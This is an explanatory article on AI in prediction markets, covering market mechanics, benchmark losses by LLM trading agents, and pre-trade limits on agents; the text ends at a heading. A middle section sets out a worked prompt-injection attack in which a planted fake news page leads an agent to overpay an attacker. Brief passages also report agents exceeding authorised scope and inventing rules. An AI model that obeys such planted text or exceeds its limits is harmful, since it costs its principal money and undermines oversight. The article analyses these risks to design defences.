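# AI-run prediction markets: limits on agents, human oversight and control of the rules

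## How a prediction market works and what can be handed to AI

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts whose payout depends on a future event, such as an election, a football match or next month's inflation figure. The basic type, called an event contract, pays a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. The company or project that runs a market is its operator. Two operators, Kalshi and Polymarket, dominate the business.

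Prediction markets have used software from the start, mainly to match buyers with sellers. AI systems can now do tasks that used to need a person, such as reading the news and betting on it, drafting a contract, and judging whether an event took place. An AI can do more damage in some of these tasks than in others because of how the market works.

### One contract from listing to payout

Suppose an operator lists the question "Will the Federal Reserve cut its interest rate in December?" Listing means publishing the question, the deadline, the source that will determine the answer and the rules for odd cases. Trading then opens. A buyer who expects a cut takes 100 YES contracts at $0.62 each and pays $62. Someone must take the other side of the trade, in effect buying 100 NO contracts at $0.38 each for $38. The two payments add up to the $100 that the winner will collect, so the operator can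 pay out without risking its own money.

If the Federal Reserve cuts rates, the YES buyer receives $100, a profit of $38 before fees. If it does not, she loses her $62. She can also sell early. If a weak jobs report pushes the price to $0.75, for example, she can sell for $75 and make a profit of $13 before fees.

Once the deadline passes, someone or something has to decide whether the event happened. This decision, called the resolution, determines who gets the $100. The oracle is the mechanism that supplies the resolution to the market. It can be a data feed, a vote, or an employee who checks the official announcement.

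Traders read the price of such a contract as a probability. A 40-cent YES contract, for example, is meant to represent a 40% chance, according to Pew Research Center's *Trading volume on prediction markets has soared in recent months* (2026). A buyer who puts the chance of a cut at 70% expects to gain 100 × (0.70 − 0.62) = $8 on her 100 contracts. If she put it at 62%, she would expect to gain nothing and would have no reason to trade. Gensyn's *The Prediction Markets We Were Promised*, an essay from a company that builds blockchain infrastructure for machine learning, gives the general rule that the expected profit on one more contract is the trader's own probability minus the price. Traders therefore buy when the price is below their estimate, sell when it is above, and stop when the two match. With enough traders, the price becomes a kind of pooled forecast.

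### When the price is a poor guide

That derivation assumes no fees, no cost of waiting and traders who are indifferent to risk, so real prices deviate from it. A contract certain to pay $1 in a year is worth only about $0.96 today to someone who can earn 4% elsewhere, unless the operator pays interest on the stake. Small traders' habits also distort prices. Chernikova (2026), in *Institutional trading on Kalshi jumped 4,124% in six months*, reports the view of Dartmouth College economist Eric Zitzewitz that some institutions trade against such habits, including a tendency to overpay for longshots. Where that tendency persists, a contract priced at 5 cents has less than a 5% chance of paying out.

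When few people are trading, the displayed price can be misleading. If the best offer to buy is $0.50 and the best offer to sell is $0.74, a website may display the midpoint, $0.62, although nobody is willing to trade at that price. A single rich trader can also affect the price. In mid-October 2024, Polymarket's price implied a 60% chance that Donald Trump would win the US presidential election, whereas earlier that month the FiveThirtyEight forecasting model had put Kamala Harris's chance at 55%. One French trader held about $30 million of Trump contracts through four accounts, so the Polymarket price may have depended heavily on one person's opinion. Trump won and the trader collected $85 million, but one election is not enough to show which forecast was better.

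The last problem is the contract's wording. Buyers are paid according to how the market is resolved, which can differ from what happened. In 2025 Polymarket traders argued over whether an outfit worn by Volodymyr Zelenskyy was a "suit". A trader could have predicted exactly what he would wear and still lost. Gensyn argues that if the operator can change or "clarify" the terms after people have bought, the price also includes a bet on how the operator will behave.

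### How buyers find sellers

Most trading runs through an order book, the list of standing offers to buy and sell. Suppose the book for the interest-rate contract holds an offer to sell 100 YES contracts at $0.62 and another to sell 400 at $0.64. The buyer above takes all 100 contracts in the first offer. If she had wanted 300, she would have bought 100 at $0.62 and 200 at $0.64, paying $190 in total, or a little over $0.63 each. Her own purchase would have pushed up the price. Liquidity is how much people can trade without moving the price against themselves.

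Market makers supply much of a prediction market's standing offers to buy and sell. A market maker is a trader, human or software, that continuously offers to do both, for example buying at $0.60 and selling at $0.62 to earn the 2-cent difference. Market makers can lose money to traders who know more than they do, so it makes sense for them to withdraw their offers when news is about to break. An order book lets them do so at once, and if no orders are left, the market may have no price at all.

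An automated market maker avoids the problem of an empty order book by using a formula that always quotes a price and takes the other side of every trade. The formula raises the YES price as people buy YES and lowers it as they sell. Somebody has to fund the market maker's losses, but with the standard formula the largest possible loss is known in advance. None of this needs AI. Kalshi and Polymarket both use order books instead, and according to Gensyn both match the orders centrally.

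### Kalshi and Polymarket

Kalshi is a New York company licensed by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US federal derivatives regulator, which claims authority over event contracts. It obtained the licence in November 2020 and opened to the public in July 2021. It is structured like a conventional exchange. Kalshi itself lists the contracts, matches the orders, holds the money and determines the outcomes under a central rulebook, and the CFTC supervises it.

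Polymarket was founded in 2020. Traders on its international platform deposit cryptocurrency and hold their positions on Polygon, a blockchain (a ledger that many computers keep jointly so that none can rewrite it alone). A program on the blockchain pays the winners once the oracle has reported an outcome. The oracle is UMA, an outside project whose "optimistic" design accepts a proposed outcome unless someone posts money to challenge it in time. Holders of UMA's token vote on disputes. The CFTC does not regulate the international platform, although Americans can reach it with software that disguises their location. Since late 2025 the company has also run Polymarket US, a separate venue that the CFTC regulates.

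According to Pew Research Center's *Prediction markets’ trading volume doubled between May and July* (2026), Kalshi's volume in July 2026 was about $40 billion, and Polymarket's two venues had a combined volume of about $13 billion. Polymarket US accounted for 39% of the Polymarket total, leaving roughly $7.9 billion for the international platform, down from $9 billion in April. Kalshi's lead has since grown. In one week of late September, it handled 80.5% of all trading, or nearly $16 billion, according to ReadWrite's *Prediction Market Volume Hits $19.46B* (2026). Gouker's *What We Learned About Robinhood And Prediction Markets In Q3 Earnings* (2026) put Kalshi's third-quarter volume at about $142 billion.

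The investment firm a16z crypto counted $123.6 billion in trading volume across all prediction markets in October, according to Basis Desk's *Prediction Markets Hit Record $123.6B October Volume* (2026). Basis Desk is an AI-written news service, so some caution is warranted, but the 58% monthly rise it reports would put September at about $78 billion, close to the monthly pace implied by ReadWrite's weekly total.

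These sums are larger than the money at stake because notional volume figures, including a16z's, value each contract at its full $1 payout. Buying 100 contracts at $0.62 counts as $100 of volume, although the buyer paid $62. For a longshot at $0.05, the volume is twenty times what the buyer paid. The gap matters most for parlays, which tend to be cheap because they pay only if several events all happen. Parlays made up about $68 billion of Kalshi's third-quarter volume.

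Most trading is on sports. Chernikova cites data in which sports and combination contracts made up about 85% of Kalshi's volume in the 30 days before 20 November 2026, and finance and economics together made up less than 1%. A football result is easy to establish. Contracts on politics and war are a small part of the volume, but their wording and facts are more often in dispute, which accounts for much of the difficulty in automating anything beyond trading.

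### Five tasks and four degrees of delegation

An operator or a trader could hand an AI any of five tasks, and who is harmed by a mistake depends on the task. In the table, a trading agent is an AI system that chooses and places trades on someone's behalf, and the principal is the person or firm whose money it uses.

| Task | What the AI would settle | Who bears a mistake first |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the terms | The question, deadline, source and rules for odd cases | Everyone who trades the contract |
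| Supplying liquidity | The price and size of standing offers | Whoever funds the offers |
| Trading | What to buy or sell, when and at what price | The principal |
| Deciding the outcome | Which side receives the money | The holders who should have won |
| Watching for abuse | Which trades or accounts to flag or freeze | Cheated traders, or innocent ones with frozen accounts |

The tasks depend on one another. Imprecise terms make a market hard to resolve, and abuse can start outside the order book. In July 2026, a Kalshi trader who analysed Spotify data to bet on song rankings noticed a suspicious jump in one song's streams. Spotify investigated and removed more than 500,000 artificial plays. Monitoring trades alone might have shown only a well-timed bet.

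Each task can also be given to the AI with more or less autonomy. At the lowest level, the AI only advises. It might estimate a 70% chance of a rate cut and leave the rest to a person. The asset manager Franklin Templeton, for example, told Chernikova that it feeds prediction-market data into its investment views through an AI "analyst" but takes no positions on specific events. At the next level, the AI prepares an order for 100 contracts at $0.62 and a person must approve it. Above that, the AI acts within fixed limits. It may, for example, buy without asking as long as it spends no more than $200 on any one contract, and separate software blocks any order over the limit. At the highest level, the AI acts and nobody can intervene in time.

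How much control people keep depends on the speed and reversibility of an AI's actions as well as on its formal permissions. A supervisor who has to approve one trade an hour can read the reasoning behind it, but with a thousand quotes a minute the same supervisor will end up clicking "approve" out of habit, whatever the procedure requires. A trader can cancel an order that is still waiting in the book but cannot undo a completed trade, while a proposed resolution can wait for hours or days before any money moves. An AI judge whose rulings are open to objection for a day may therefore leave people more control than a fast trading agent with a modest budget. If the judge's ruling triggered an immediate payout on a blockchain, the operator would have no simple way to recover the money.

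### Players and rules

The Block's *Vitalik Buterin details four ways cryptocurrency and AI can overlap* (2024) reports that in January 2024 Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, distinguished four roles for AI: an actor in a system, an interface to it, its rules, and an end in itself. He thought AI as an actor was the most viable in the short term. Fernau's *Vitalik Buterin Outlines Synergies Between AI and Blockchains* explains that he used prediction markets as his example because AIs could bet on events whose payouts are too small to be worth a person's time, while people continue to design the mechanism roughly as before.

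He called using AI as part of the rules the "most risky" application, where designers "need to tread the most carefully" (quoted in Blockhead, 2024).

Traders can profit from correcting an AI trader's mistake, but not an AI judge's. Suppose a trading agent misreads a speech and buys YES at $0.80 when the true chance is 50%. The person or firm it trades for overpays, and every better-informed trader has a reason to sell to it until the price falls back. If an AI judge misreads the same speech and resolves the contract YES, no trade can reverse the decision, and the holders of NO lose their money unless a further authority overrules the judge.

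Trading is a player's task, and so is market making by a firm that competes with other firms. Deciding outcomes is part of controlling the rules, as is writing terms once trading has opened on them. Monitoring can be either. Software that sends a suspicious trade to an investigator is advisory, whereas software that freezes the account enforces a rule. The distinction is not sharp, because many AI players making the same mistake together can distort a market without having any power over its rules.

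ForkLog's *Vitalik Buterin warns against naive AI governance in crypto* reports that Buterin warned of this danger again in September 2025. He said that if an AI allocates funding, people will put a jailbreak (text that tricks a model into dropping its instructions) and a demand for all the money in as many places as they can. He was talking about grants for crypto projects, but every holder of a losing position in a prediction market would have the same incentive to plant such text where the AI that resolves the contract will read it.

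### What already runs, and what remains a proposal

Ordinary software matches orders fully automatically. AI systems already trade too. *AI Agents x Prediction Markets* (David, 2024), a five-minute talk at an Ethereum conference in November 2024, presented live examples of autonomous agents in these markets. Their share of today's volume is unknown. Kalshi told Chernikova that institutions, excluding market makers, traded $26.3 billion in October 2026, up from $622.7 million in April, but that total does not separate AI systems from people or older kinds of trading program. Some of the funds behind it are building systematic strategies on prediction-market data, while others are still looking into the possibilities. AQR Capital Management, for example, said it was exploring whether its models suit direct trading.

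Specialist firms also supply liquidity. Jump Trading, for example, did so in April 2026 for one of Kalshi's first customised block trades, on California's carbon allowance auction. Conventional pricing software handles fast quoting, and a language model has no obvious advantage at it. Financial exchanges have also long used software to flag odd trading patterns, but the exchange itself imposes penalties. In April 2026, Kalshi fined and suspended three congressional candidates for betting on their own campaigns.

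People have kept the most control over setting a market's terms and deciding its outcome. Gensyn describes market creation, liquidity, resolution and settlement on both Kalshi and Polymarket as subject to human discretion or governance. A program can settle a market alone if the outcome needs no judgement, such as a number already recorded on a blockchain. Letting AI decide contested outcomes, with no person able to overrule it, is still only an ambition of vendors and designers.

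In an essay, Gensyn objects that people in prediction markets commit money under one set of terms and may be paid under another. It says that Polymarket's operator can "clarify" almost every part of a market's rules until the final resolution, and that some traders deliberately bet on how disputes will go. Gensyn proposes fixing the wording, sources and dispute rules when trading opens, and admitting only questions whose answers others can audit. Markets would also use formula-based market makers and resolution procedures that anyone can rerun. The proposal combines AI with new oracle designs and methods for verifying a computation, and Gensyn acknowledges that it will be hard to carry out. Gensyn builds this kind of infrastructure, so it would gain if operators adopted the proposal.

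The complaint is fair, and locked terms would answer part of it, because an operator could no longer change the rules. But vague words would remain vague. A locked rule about a suit still leaves open what counts as a suit, and an AI that decides does so with a model, instructions and sources that somebody chose. Discretion moves to different people and an earlier point, which may well be an improvement, since traders could inspect those choices before they buy. This helps less when the facts can't be established. One of Gensyn's examples is a 2025 market on whether the Fordow nuclear facility had been destroyed. The countries involved gave conflicting accounts, and no neutral party could get in to look. A procedure that anyone can rerun would have produced the same answer every time, but with no better evidence behind it.

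## Limiting what a trading agent may do

A trading agent's principal pays for its mistakes, so how much freedom the agent should have depends on how well it trades. In the trials published in 2026, agents built on language models mostly lost money.

### How well agents trade

Arora and Malpani (2026), in *PredictionMarketBench*, tested trading programs on recordings of Kalshi's order books, so that every program faced the same prices. They used four events from January 2026: Bitcoin's daily high, New York's high temperature for the day, a college football game and a professional football game. Each program began each event with $1,000. The simulator charged a fee of 7% × price × (1 − price) on orders that took a standing offer, or 1.75 cents on a 50-cent contract. A contract bought at 50 cents therefore needed more than a 51.75% chance of paying out for the buyer to expect a profit. The fee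 was a quarter as much for orders that waited in the book for someone else to take them.

An agent running on gpt-4.1-nano, a small and cheap OpenAI model, lost $110.62 over the four events, or 2.77% of its money. A program that placed small orders at random lost 0.13%. A simple trading rule called Bollinger Bands, which buys when a price falls well below its recent average and sells when it rises well above, gained 1.67% without any information about the events.

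The agent lost more than the random program mainly because it traded far more, 2,077 contracts against 83. It lost about 5 cents per contract, while the random program lost about 6. The winning rule's record is also weak evidence, since $64.10 of its $66.68 profit came from the Bitcoin event. A test with four events and one small model is too limited to show how AI agents trade in general.

Stronger models have also lost, this time with real money. In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six leading models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GLM-4.7 and two versions of Grok. Each agent made decisions every 15 to 45 minutes, could search the web and keep notes, and traded without anyone overriding its choices. All six lost money, about 24% on average. Losses ranged from 16.0% for GLM-4.7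 to 30.8% for Grok 4.1 Fast.

On Kalshi, the agents could trade only 29 series of markets that the researchers had picked, and between 71% and 97% of each model's settled positions were on the weather. From 9 February the same models also traded on Polymarket, where they could search for any market they liked, and they lost 1.1% there on average. Zhang and colleagues contrast this with an average Kalshi loss of 22.6% over the same four weeks, but that figure is hard to reconcile with their other results. The average Kalshi account was already down 13.8% by 14 February and finished down about 24%, which implies a fall of about 12% over the last three weeks. The models also traded less on Polymarket (481 times in four weeks, compared with 2,916 times in eight weeks on Kalshi), and one never traded there. Smaller bets may account for some of the smaller loss.

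These models are no longer the newest. In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 150 questions taken from Polymarket and Kalshi in September 2026. They saved the results of four web search services while each question was still open, then gave the models those results after the outcome was known, so that no model could find the answer in a page updated later. They measured accuracy by the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (the Brier score), where lower is better and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25. The markets' opening prices scored 0.215, and every model did worse. In a separate trading mode, where the agents could buy, hold or sell, all four lost money on average, although the margin of error for positions held to the end included breaking even. None of the four is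 its developer's flagship, so a stronger model might do better.

There is some evidence that a better model would not help much. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) replayed 416 situations from their own crypto trading platform to three recent models. They found no measurable difference in the quality of the models' decisions, although the most expensive model cost about 25 times as much to run as the cheapest. The test covered short-term crypto trading, where almost nobody can predict prices. Better models may have more of an advantage on questions where careful reading helps.

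People also lose money in these markets. CBS News' *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds* describes a study of nearly 82,000 Polymarket accounts by the Anti-Corruption Data Collective, an advocacy group. More than half lost money on the midterm elections, and the top 1% of accounts took 91% of the profits. The group says the winners included many automated traders, so software can make money in these markets. But a principal who gives a general-purpose model money to trade with should expect to lose some of it, and the practical problem is deciding in advance how much loss to allow.

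### Where to enforce a limit

Suppose a principal wants no order to exceed $50. She can write this limit in the prompt, the instructions that the model reads before each decision. The agent's own software can check each order after the model writes it. If she keeps her money in a crypto wallet controlled by a smart contract (a program on a blockchain), the contract can block payments over $50. Her broker or the exchange can also reject larger orders. All of these except the prompt can stop an order that the model has already decided to place. An automatic check that can block an order before it reaches the market is called a pre-trade control.

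Limits written into a prompt are unreliable because small changes in the prompt's wording or layout can change what the model does. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (2026), an earlier paper by Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, describes DX Terminal Pro, a 21-day event in which 3,505 agents traded crypto tokens with their users' money. While preparing the event, the developers moved a sentence about the 2.3% trading fee from the eighth paragraph of the prompt to the first. The share of the model's written reasoning that mentioned fees rose from 3% to 74%, although the wording, the model and the market were the same. In other tests, 57% of decisions to sell cited rules that the model had invented, such as "Hierarchy rule #2". The developers cut this to 3% by removing legal-sounding language and telling the model that its past decisions were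 not precedents.

A model can also state a risk correctly and then ignore it. On their later platform, Barton and colleagues' agents traded perpetual futures, which are bets on a price made partly with borrowed money. If the price moves too far the wrong way, the exchange liquidates the position, which means it closes the position and the trader loses the collateral. The developers tried requiring agents to calculate how close they were to liquidation before opening a position. The agents did so in 45% of cases, but bet the same amounts. Those that stated the figure were liquidated in 5.8% of cases, against 1.2% for those that did not, probably because agents stated it when they were already planning an aggressive trade. Event contracts paid for in full carry no risk of liquidation, but the same problem applies to a prompt that tells a model to consider its losses before buying.

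*LiveMACE* (2026) tested five leading models in about 30 days of simulated trading in shares and cryptocurrencies and gave each a "Rule Satisfaction Score" between 0 and 1. Scores ranged from 0.612 for Qwen3-Max to 0.872 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In laboratory tests during 2026, AI agents also exceeded the scope that people had authorised. A principal should therefore expect a model to follow the limits in its prompt usually but not always.

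Checks in the agent's own software are better, because code that rejects orders over $50 does so whatever argument the model produces, but they can still fail. Barton and colleagues' platform let agents attach an automatic exit to a new position, but in one 48-hour period a software error left 24 of 35 new positions without one. The agent opened the position first and then tried to set up the exit, and the second step failed. Barton and colleagues recommend sending both as a single instruction, so that the position opens only if the exit is in place. An agent with permission to run code or edit files might also be able to change a check that runs on the same machine.

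The broker or exchange can enforce a limit even if the agent's software is broken or someone has taken it over. It also has reliable records of what the principal owns, whereas the model may recall them incorrectly. But an exchange can track only trades on its own platform. If the principal sets a total limit of $300 on Kalshi and another of $300 on Polymarket, the agent can put $600 at risk. A limit that covers both requires either one broker that handles all the trading or a single pot of money from which the agent funds every account.

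### What each limit prevents

The table gives possible settings for a principal with $1,000. The third column lists who could enforce each limit from outside the agent, if they choose to offer it.

| Limit | Example | Who can enforce it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap per order | $50 | Wallet, broker or exchange | Many small orders |
| Cap on total exposure | $300 in open positions | Broker or exchange | New bets after old ones lose |
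| Daily loss limit | 10% of the day's opening balance | Broker or exchange | Smaller losses every day |
| Cumulative loss stop | $250 in total | Broker or exchange | Losses up to $250 |
| Permitted markets | Interest rates and inflation | Wallet, broker or exchange | Bad trades in those markets |
| No withdrawals | Trading rights only | Wallet, broker or exchange | Losses through trading |
| Expiry | 30 days | Wallet, broker or exchange | Anything before the deadline |
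| Human approval | Orders above $25 | Wallet or broker | Orders of $24.99 |

A cap on each order mainly protects against typing errors and sudden bad decisions. A cap on total exposure matters more, because an agent that can place a $50 order every five minutes can spend $1,000 in under two hours. Buyers can lose only what they paid, so open positions that cost $300 including fees can lose at most $300.

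An exposure cap can still allow too much money to depend on one event. Zhang and colleagues barred their agents from putting more than 15% of an account into any one market, but several markets, such as those on different temperatures for the same city, can depend on the same thing. On 11 February one of the Grok models lost 8.99% of its account in less than six hours when several related positions settled against it. *Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) presents a trading agent, Raven-Agent, that has a separate cap for all contracts on the same event. This helps, but somebody still has to decide which contracts belong together, because an unusually warm week might affect New York's temperature, Miami's temperature and the price of natural gas.

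#### Loss limits

Loss limits need more care with event contracts than with shares. Suppose an agent pays $0.62 each for 100 YES contracts on an interest-rate cut and sets a stop loss to sell them automatically if the price falls to $0.50. The central bank then announces that rates will stay the same. The price may drop from $0.62 to $0.02 with no buyers in between, so the agent loses almost all of its $62 despite the stop loss. A stop loss works when prices fall gradually, but it is unreliable when news settles the question at once.

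A daily loss limit has a similar gap if it only blocks new orders after the money is gone. Take a limit of $100 a day together with an exposure cap of $300. An agent could lose $99, open another $300 of positions before reaching the limit, and lose those too, for a total of $399. To guarantee that the day's loss stays within $100, the broker has to assume that every open position will fail. It should accept an order only if

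losses so far today + cost of open positions + cost of the new order ≤ $100.

The first term counts only losses on closed positions. The cost of open positions includes any carried over from earlier days, and each cost includes fees. This rule is strict because it leaves the agent no more than $100 at risk at any time. A principal who finds it too tight could set a higher figure and would still know the true maximum.

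Even a perfect daily limit doesn't protect the account over a month. Suppose the agent starts with $1,000 and may lose up to 10% of its remaining balance each day. If it hits the limit every day, it has $900 after one day, $810 after two and about $478 after a week. After 30 days it has

$1,000 × 0.9³⁰ ≈ $42.

The agent has obeyed its limit every day and lost almost 96% of the money. A fixed limit of $100 a day would be worse here, since the account would be empty after ten days. The principal therefore also needs a cumulative stop, which ends trading once total losses reach a set amount. With a stop at $250, the agent would have to quit during the third day with $750 left, provided the broker again counts open positions as if they had already failed.

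A daily loss limit can miss slow losses that add up. The worst model in Prediction Arena lost 30.8% over 57 days, or about 0.6% a day. The largest single-session loss that Zhang and colleagues recorded for any model was 8.99%, on 11 February. A daily limit of 10% might therefore never have stopped any of the six agents, although all of them lost at least 16% overall.

The principal also has to choose a starting point for measuring the loss. Raven-Agent stops opening positions when the account has fallen by a set fraction from its highest value. The Grok model that lost heavily on 11 February had reached $11,554.85 five days earlier and finished the trial at $7,999. A 20% stop measured from the original $10,000 would have triggered at $8,000, too late to prevent the loss. A 20% stop measured from the peak would have triggered at about $9,244 and probably saved more than $1,000. But a peak-based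 stop is also more likely to shut down an agent after a lucky run has temporarily raised its account value.

#### Permissions

A list of permitted markets keeps an agent away from contracts that the principal doesn't understand, can't legally trade, or couldn't sell because hardly anyone else trades them, but it doesn't improve the agent's forecasts. The agents in Prediction Arena lost more when they traded from a fixed list than when they could search freely, and the list seems to have pushed them towards weather markets. A short list is a poor choice if every market on it rewards the same skill and the model lacks that skill.

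The most clear-cut protection is to let an agent trade without letting it withdraw. In DX Terminal Pro, a smart contract held each user's money and gave the agent and the owner different permissions. The agent could exchange one approved token for another, but it could not withdraw funds, change its settings or call other contracts. The owner could withdraw spare money, pause the agent or order it to sell everything. A thief who stole the agent's credentials could have made bad trades but could not have sent the money directly to himself.

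Permission to trade should also expire. On Barton and colleagues' later platform, one agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that the user had already deleted from the settings but that was still in the agent's notes. It was still citing that strategy three weeks later. If the broker or wallet cancels the agent's access on a fixed date, the agent can't trade after that date, whatever its notes contain.

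Human approval is useful for rare, large orders. Claude Opus 4.5 made 886 trades during Prediction Arena, or about 16 a day, and few people would keep studying each one. Requiring approval only for orders above a threshold reduces the work, but an agent can get under a $25 threshold by splitting a $100 order into five orders of $20. It might do this without intending to evade the check, for example because smaller orders get better prices. The threshold should therefore apply to the total amount the agent spends in one market over a day.

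### Controls in real products

Public, a New York investing app, began offering agents that trade Kalshi contracts in September 2026. *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that users describe a strategy in ordinary language and Public's AI turns it into fixed rules. The app shows the rules as a diagram and runs them only after the user approves them. They run as ordinary code, which can't trade outside the conditions the user chose. Kalshi supplies the contracts and handles the trades.

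This design uses AI to write the strategy but not to make individual trades. It avoids most of the problems with prompts, since no model decides at each trade how seriously to take an instruction. But the user has to spot any mistake in advance. Suppose she asks to "buy when a rate cut looks cheap" and approves a rule that buys 20 YES contracts whenever the price is below $0.40. If the chance of a cut collapses, the agent may keep buying as the price falls, exactly as she approved. Grigera Naón mentions no cap on spending or losses, and without one the product's safety depends heavily on whether users think to add limits to their own rules.

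Coinbase, a US crypto exchange, took a different approach with Agentic Wallets, introduced in February 2026. The model can make decisions as it goes along, but the owner can cap its spending per transaction and per session. Coinbase keeps the private key, the secret code that controls the wallet, where the model can't read it. These controls suit many kinds of payment and aren't specific to prediction markets. A spending cap also applies equally to sensible and terrible bets. If the agent can start a new session after using up the old one, the cap slows its losses but doesn't limit their total.

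Olas, a crypto project that distributes autonomous agents, gives its prediction-market agents more freedom. The user puts money in a wallet, and the agent chooses and places the bets. The most dependable limit in such an arrangement is the size of the deposit. Someone who would be upset to lose more than $200 should deposit no more than $200, however good the agent's other controls are, and should not set up automatic top-ups.

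DX Terminal Pro combined several of these ideas. Users set the largest trade as a percentage between 5% and 100%, and software outside the model enforced this limit. The software also checked balances, allowed only certain tokens and rejected trades at prices too far from the expected one. Barton and colleagues report that 99.9% of the transactions that passed these checks settled successfully. But even controls that work can leave an agent free to lose most of the money through valid trades. Only 16.2% of the accounts finished with a profit, and the median account kept less than half its value. Users as a group withdrew 92% of the crypto they had deposited, so either the larger accounts or a few big winners did much better than the median. The tokens were highly speculative, and fees and the tournament's rules made profits harder to earn.

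### Turning an agent against its principal

An agent that reads the web is open to prompt injection, in which someone plants text for a model to obey. Buterin expected people to try this on an AI that allocates funding. The simplest attack on a trading agent would be to plant an instruction to send its money to the attacker. A ban on withdrawals stops that, but the attacker can still get the money by trading on the market.

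Suppose a rarely traded contract has a 5% chance of paying out. The attacker buys 500 YES contracts for $0.05 each, or $25 in total, and offers to sell them for $0.60. He then publishes a fake news report with a note telling trading assistants that officials have confirmed the event and that YES is worth buying at up to $0.65. An agent with the limits in the table finds the page and places six orders of 83 contracts each at $0.60. Each order costs $49.80, so the agent spends $298.80 in total on contracts worth about $25. The attacker has made roughly $274.

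The agent stayed within its caps on order size and total exposure. It made no withdrawals, and if the contract was on the permitted list, it traded only where allowed. Human approval might have caught the orders, since they were above $25, but only if the person checked the source instead of trusting the agent's summary. The limits did reduce the damage. Without the exposure cap, the agent could have spent the whole $1,000 if the attacker had enough contracts to sell.

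Other controls would make the attack harder. A cap of $100 per market would reduce the loss to about $92. The broker could also refuse any order priced far above recent trades, but in a quiet market the attacker might create those trades himself with two accounts. Banning the agent from markets with little genuine trading would help, because those are the markets where one person can most easily control the price.

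Another option is to separate the model that reads from the software that trades. This is roughly how Raven-Agent works: its model produces a probability, and ordinary software decides whether to trade and how much to stake. With this separation, an instruction on a malicious page can't make the software buy 500 contracts, but false information on the page can still lead the model to rate an unlikely event as almost certain. If the model reports a 95% chance when the price is $0.60, the contract will look underpriced even under cautious trading rules.

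What an agent reads strongly affects its forecasts, even when nobody is trying to deceive it. Tao and colleagues found that switching search services could change a model's Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the gap between the best and worst models. They studied ordinary search results, so their findings don't show how often an attack would succeed, but they suggest that someone who could manipulate those results could substantially influence the agent's trades. A single planted page could also mislead every agent that uses the same search service.

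Public's agents are less exposed because once the user has approved the rules, the code that runs them doesn't need to read any text from the web. Attackers could still try to trigger the rules. If many users have told their agents to buy whenever a contract rises above $0.70, an attacker could push up the price in a quiet market and sell to them. This is ordinary market manipulation and doesn't require AI, but fixed rules make the agents' response easy to predict.

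### What limits cost

Limits stop good trades as well as bad ones. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this is true of their own 15% cap. They give the example of a model that correctly estimates a 90% chance of an event when the contract costs $0.60, and say it should be able to make a large bet.

The Kelly criterion is a formula for how much to bet. If p is the true probability and q is the price, the share of the bankroll that gives the fastest long-run growth is

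(p − q) / (1 − q).

In this example, the uncapped stake is (0.90 − 0.60) / 0.40, or 75% of the agent's money. An agent with $10,000 would stake $7,500 and expect to gain $3,750, because each dollar it spends returns $1.50 on average. The 15% cap limits the stake to $1,500 and the expected gain to $750, so it costs the principal $3,000 in expected profit.

All of this assumes that the model's 90% estimate is right. If the true chance is 60%, the bet has no expected profit and a 40% chance of losing everything staked, which is $7,500 without the cap and $1,500 with it. If the true chance is 50%, the expected loss is $1,250 without the cap and $250 with it. The more the agent's estimate differs from the market price, the more likely it is that the agent has missed something, since the models in ForecastGym were less accurate than the market. If an agent has no record of beating market prices,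 most of the profit that a cap appears to give up probably doesn't exist.

Because estimates are unreliable, traders often stake only a fraction of the Kelly amount. Wang and colleagues' agent stakes a quarter of it. If the agent had $1,000 and estimated a 70% chance of a rate cut when the contract cost $0.62, the full Kelly stake would be about $211 and it would stake about $53. It then applies its caps on single trades, total exposure and exposure to one event, along with its stop loss and halt after large losses.

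To test whether these controls help, Wang and colleagues replayed archived Polymarket forecasts under five trading policies. Buying $10 of every contract that was underpriced by the model's estimate lost 10.7%. Staking more on contracts that looked more underpriced, without filtering the trades, lost 55.5%. Staking $10 on each of the 42 trades that passed the agent's checks lost 4.7%. The complete system, which made the same 42 trades but varied the stakes, gained 15.9%.

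The filters therefore didn't give up any profit in this test, and they cut the loss from $62 to $20. The 15.9% gain is less convincing. It came from different stakes on only 42 trades, some of which had not settled, so the researchers valued those at market prices. The forecasts were also poor. Their Brier score was 0.329 over the whole archive and 0.258 for the filtered selection, both worse than the 0.25 that always answering 50% would give. A trader can profit from inaccurate forecasts if market prices are even less accurate, but with so few trades, luck is at least as likely an explanation.

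Barton and colleagues studied a larger sample of 6,400 crypto trading positions. They estimated that closing each position automatically after a 2% fall or a 4% rise would have improved the average result by 0.39 percentage points, with about 60% of the improvement coming from avoiding the worst losses. This supports using limits to reduce losses, but none of the 16 exit rules they tested would have made the agents profitable. Most of the accounts used simulated money, and prices in these markets usually move more smoothly than the price of an event contract does when news breaks.

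A harder objection is that users will raise the limits. Someone who has just lost $250 may want to win it back, and someone whose agent has been winning may feel that the cap is holding it back. The evidence from Barton and colleagues' platform is indirect, but it shows that users' choices can matter a great deal. Agents that chased recent price moves with the trading-frequency setting at its maximum accounted for only about 11% of positions but 128 of the 205 liquidations. None of 411 positions that used the same strategy at lower frequencies was liquidated. In DX Terminal Pro, a user could raise the maximum trade to 100%, which effectively removed the limit.

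Brokers and wallet providers can make this harder without taking the decision away from users. They could apply a reduction in a limit at once but delay an increase until the next day, when the user may have calmed down. They could also set a ceiling for new agents and raise it only after an agent has a record of real trades. The agent itself should be unable to change a limit, and ideally unable to send the user a persuasive request to change one during a losing run. A determined user can still open an account elsewhere, but he would have to do it deliberately, with new money, and the agent couldn't do it for him.

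## AI as market maker: setting prices and supplying liquidity

A market maker's bad quote costs its backer money, as a trading agent's bad bet does, but it also changes the price that everyone else sees. How much an AI market maker can lose depends on what it controls. If a formula sets the prices, the operator can know the largest possible loss in advance, but an AI that quotes freely on an order book can lose its whole account.

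### Hanson's formula

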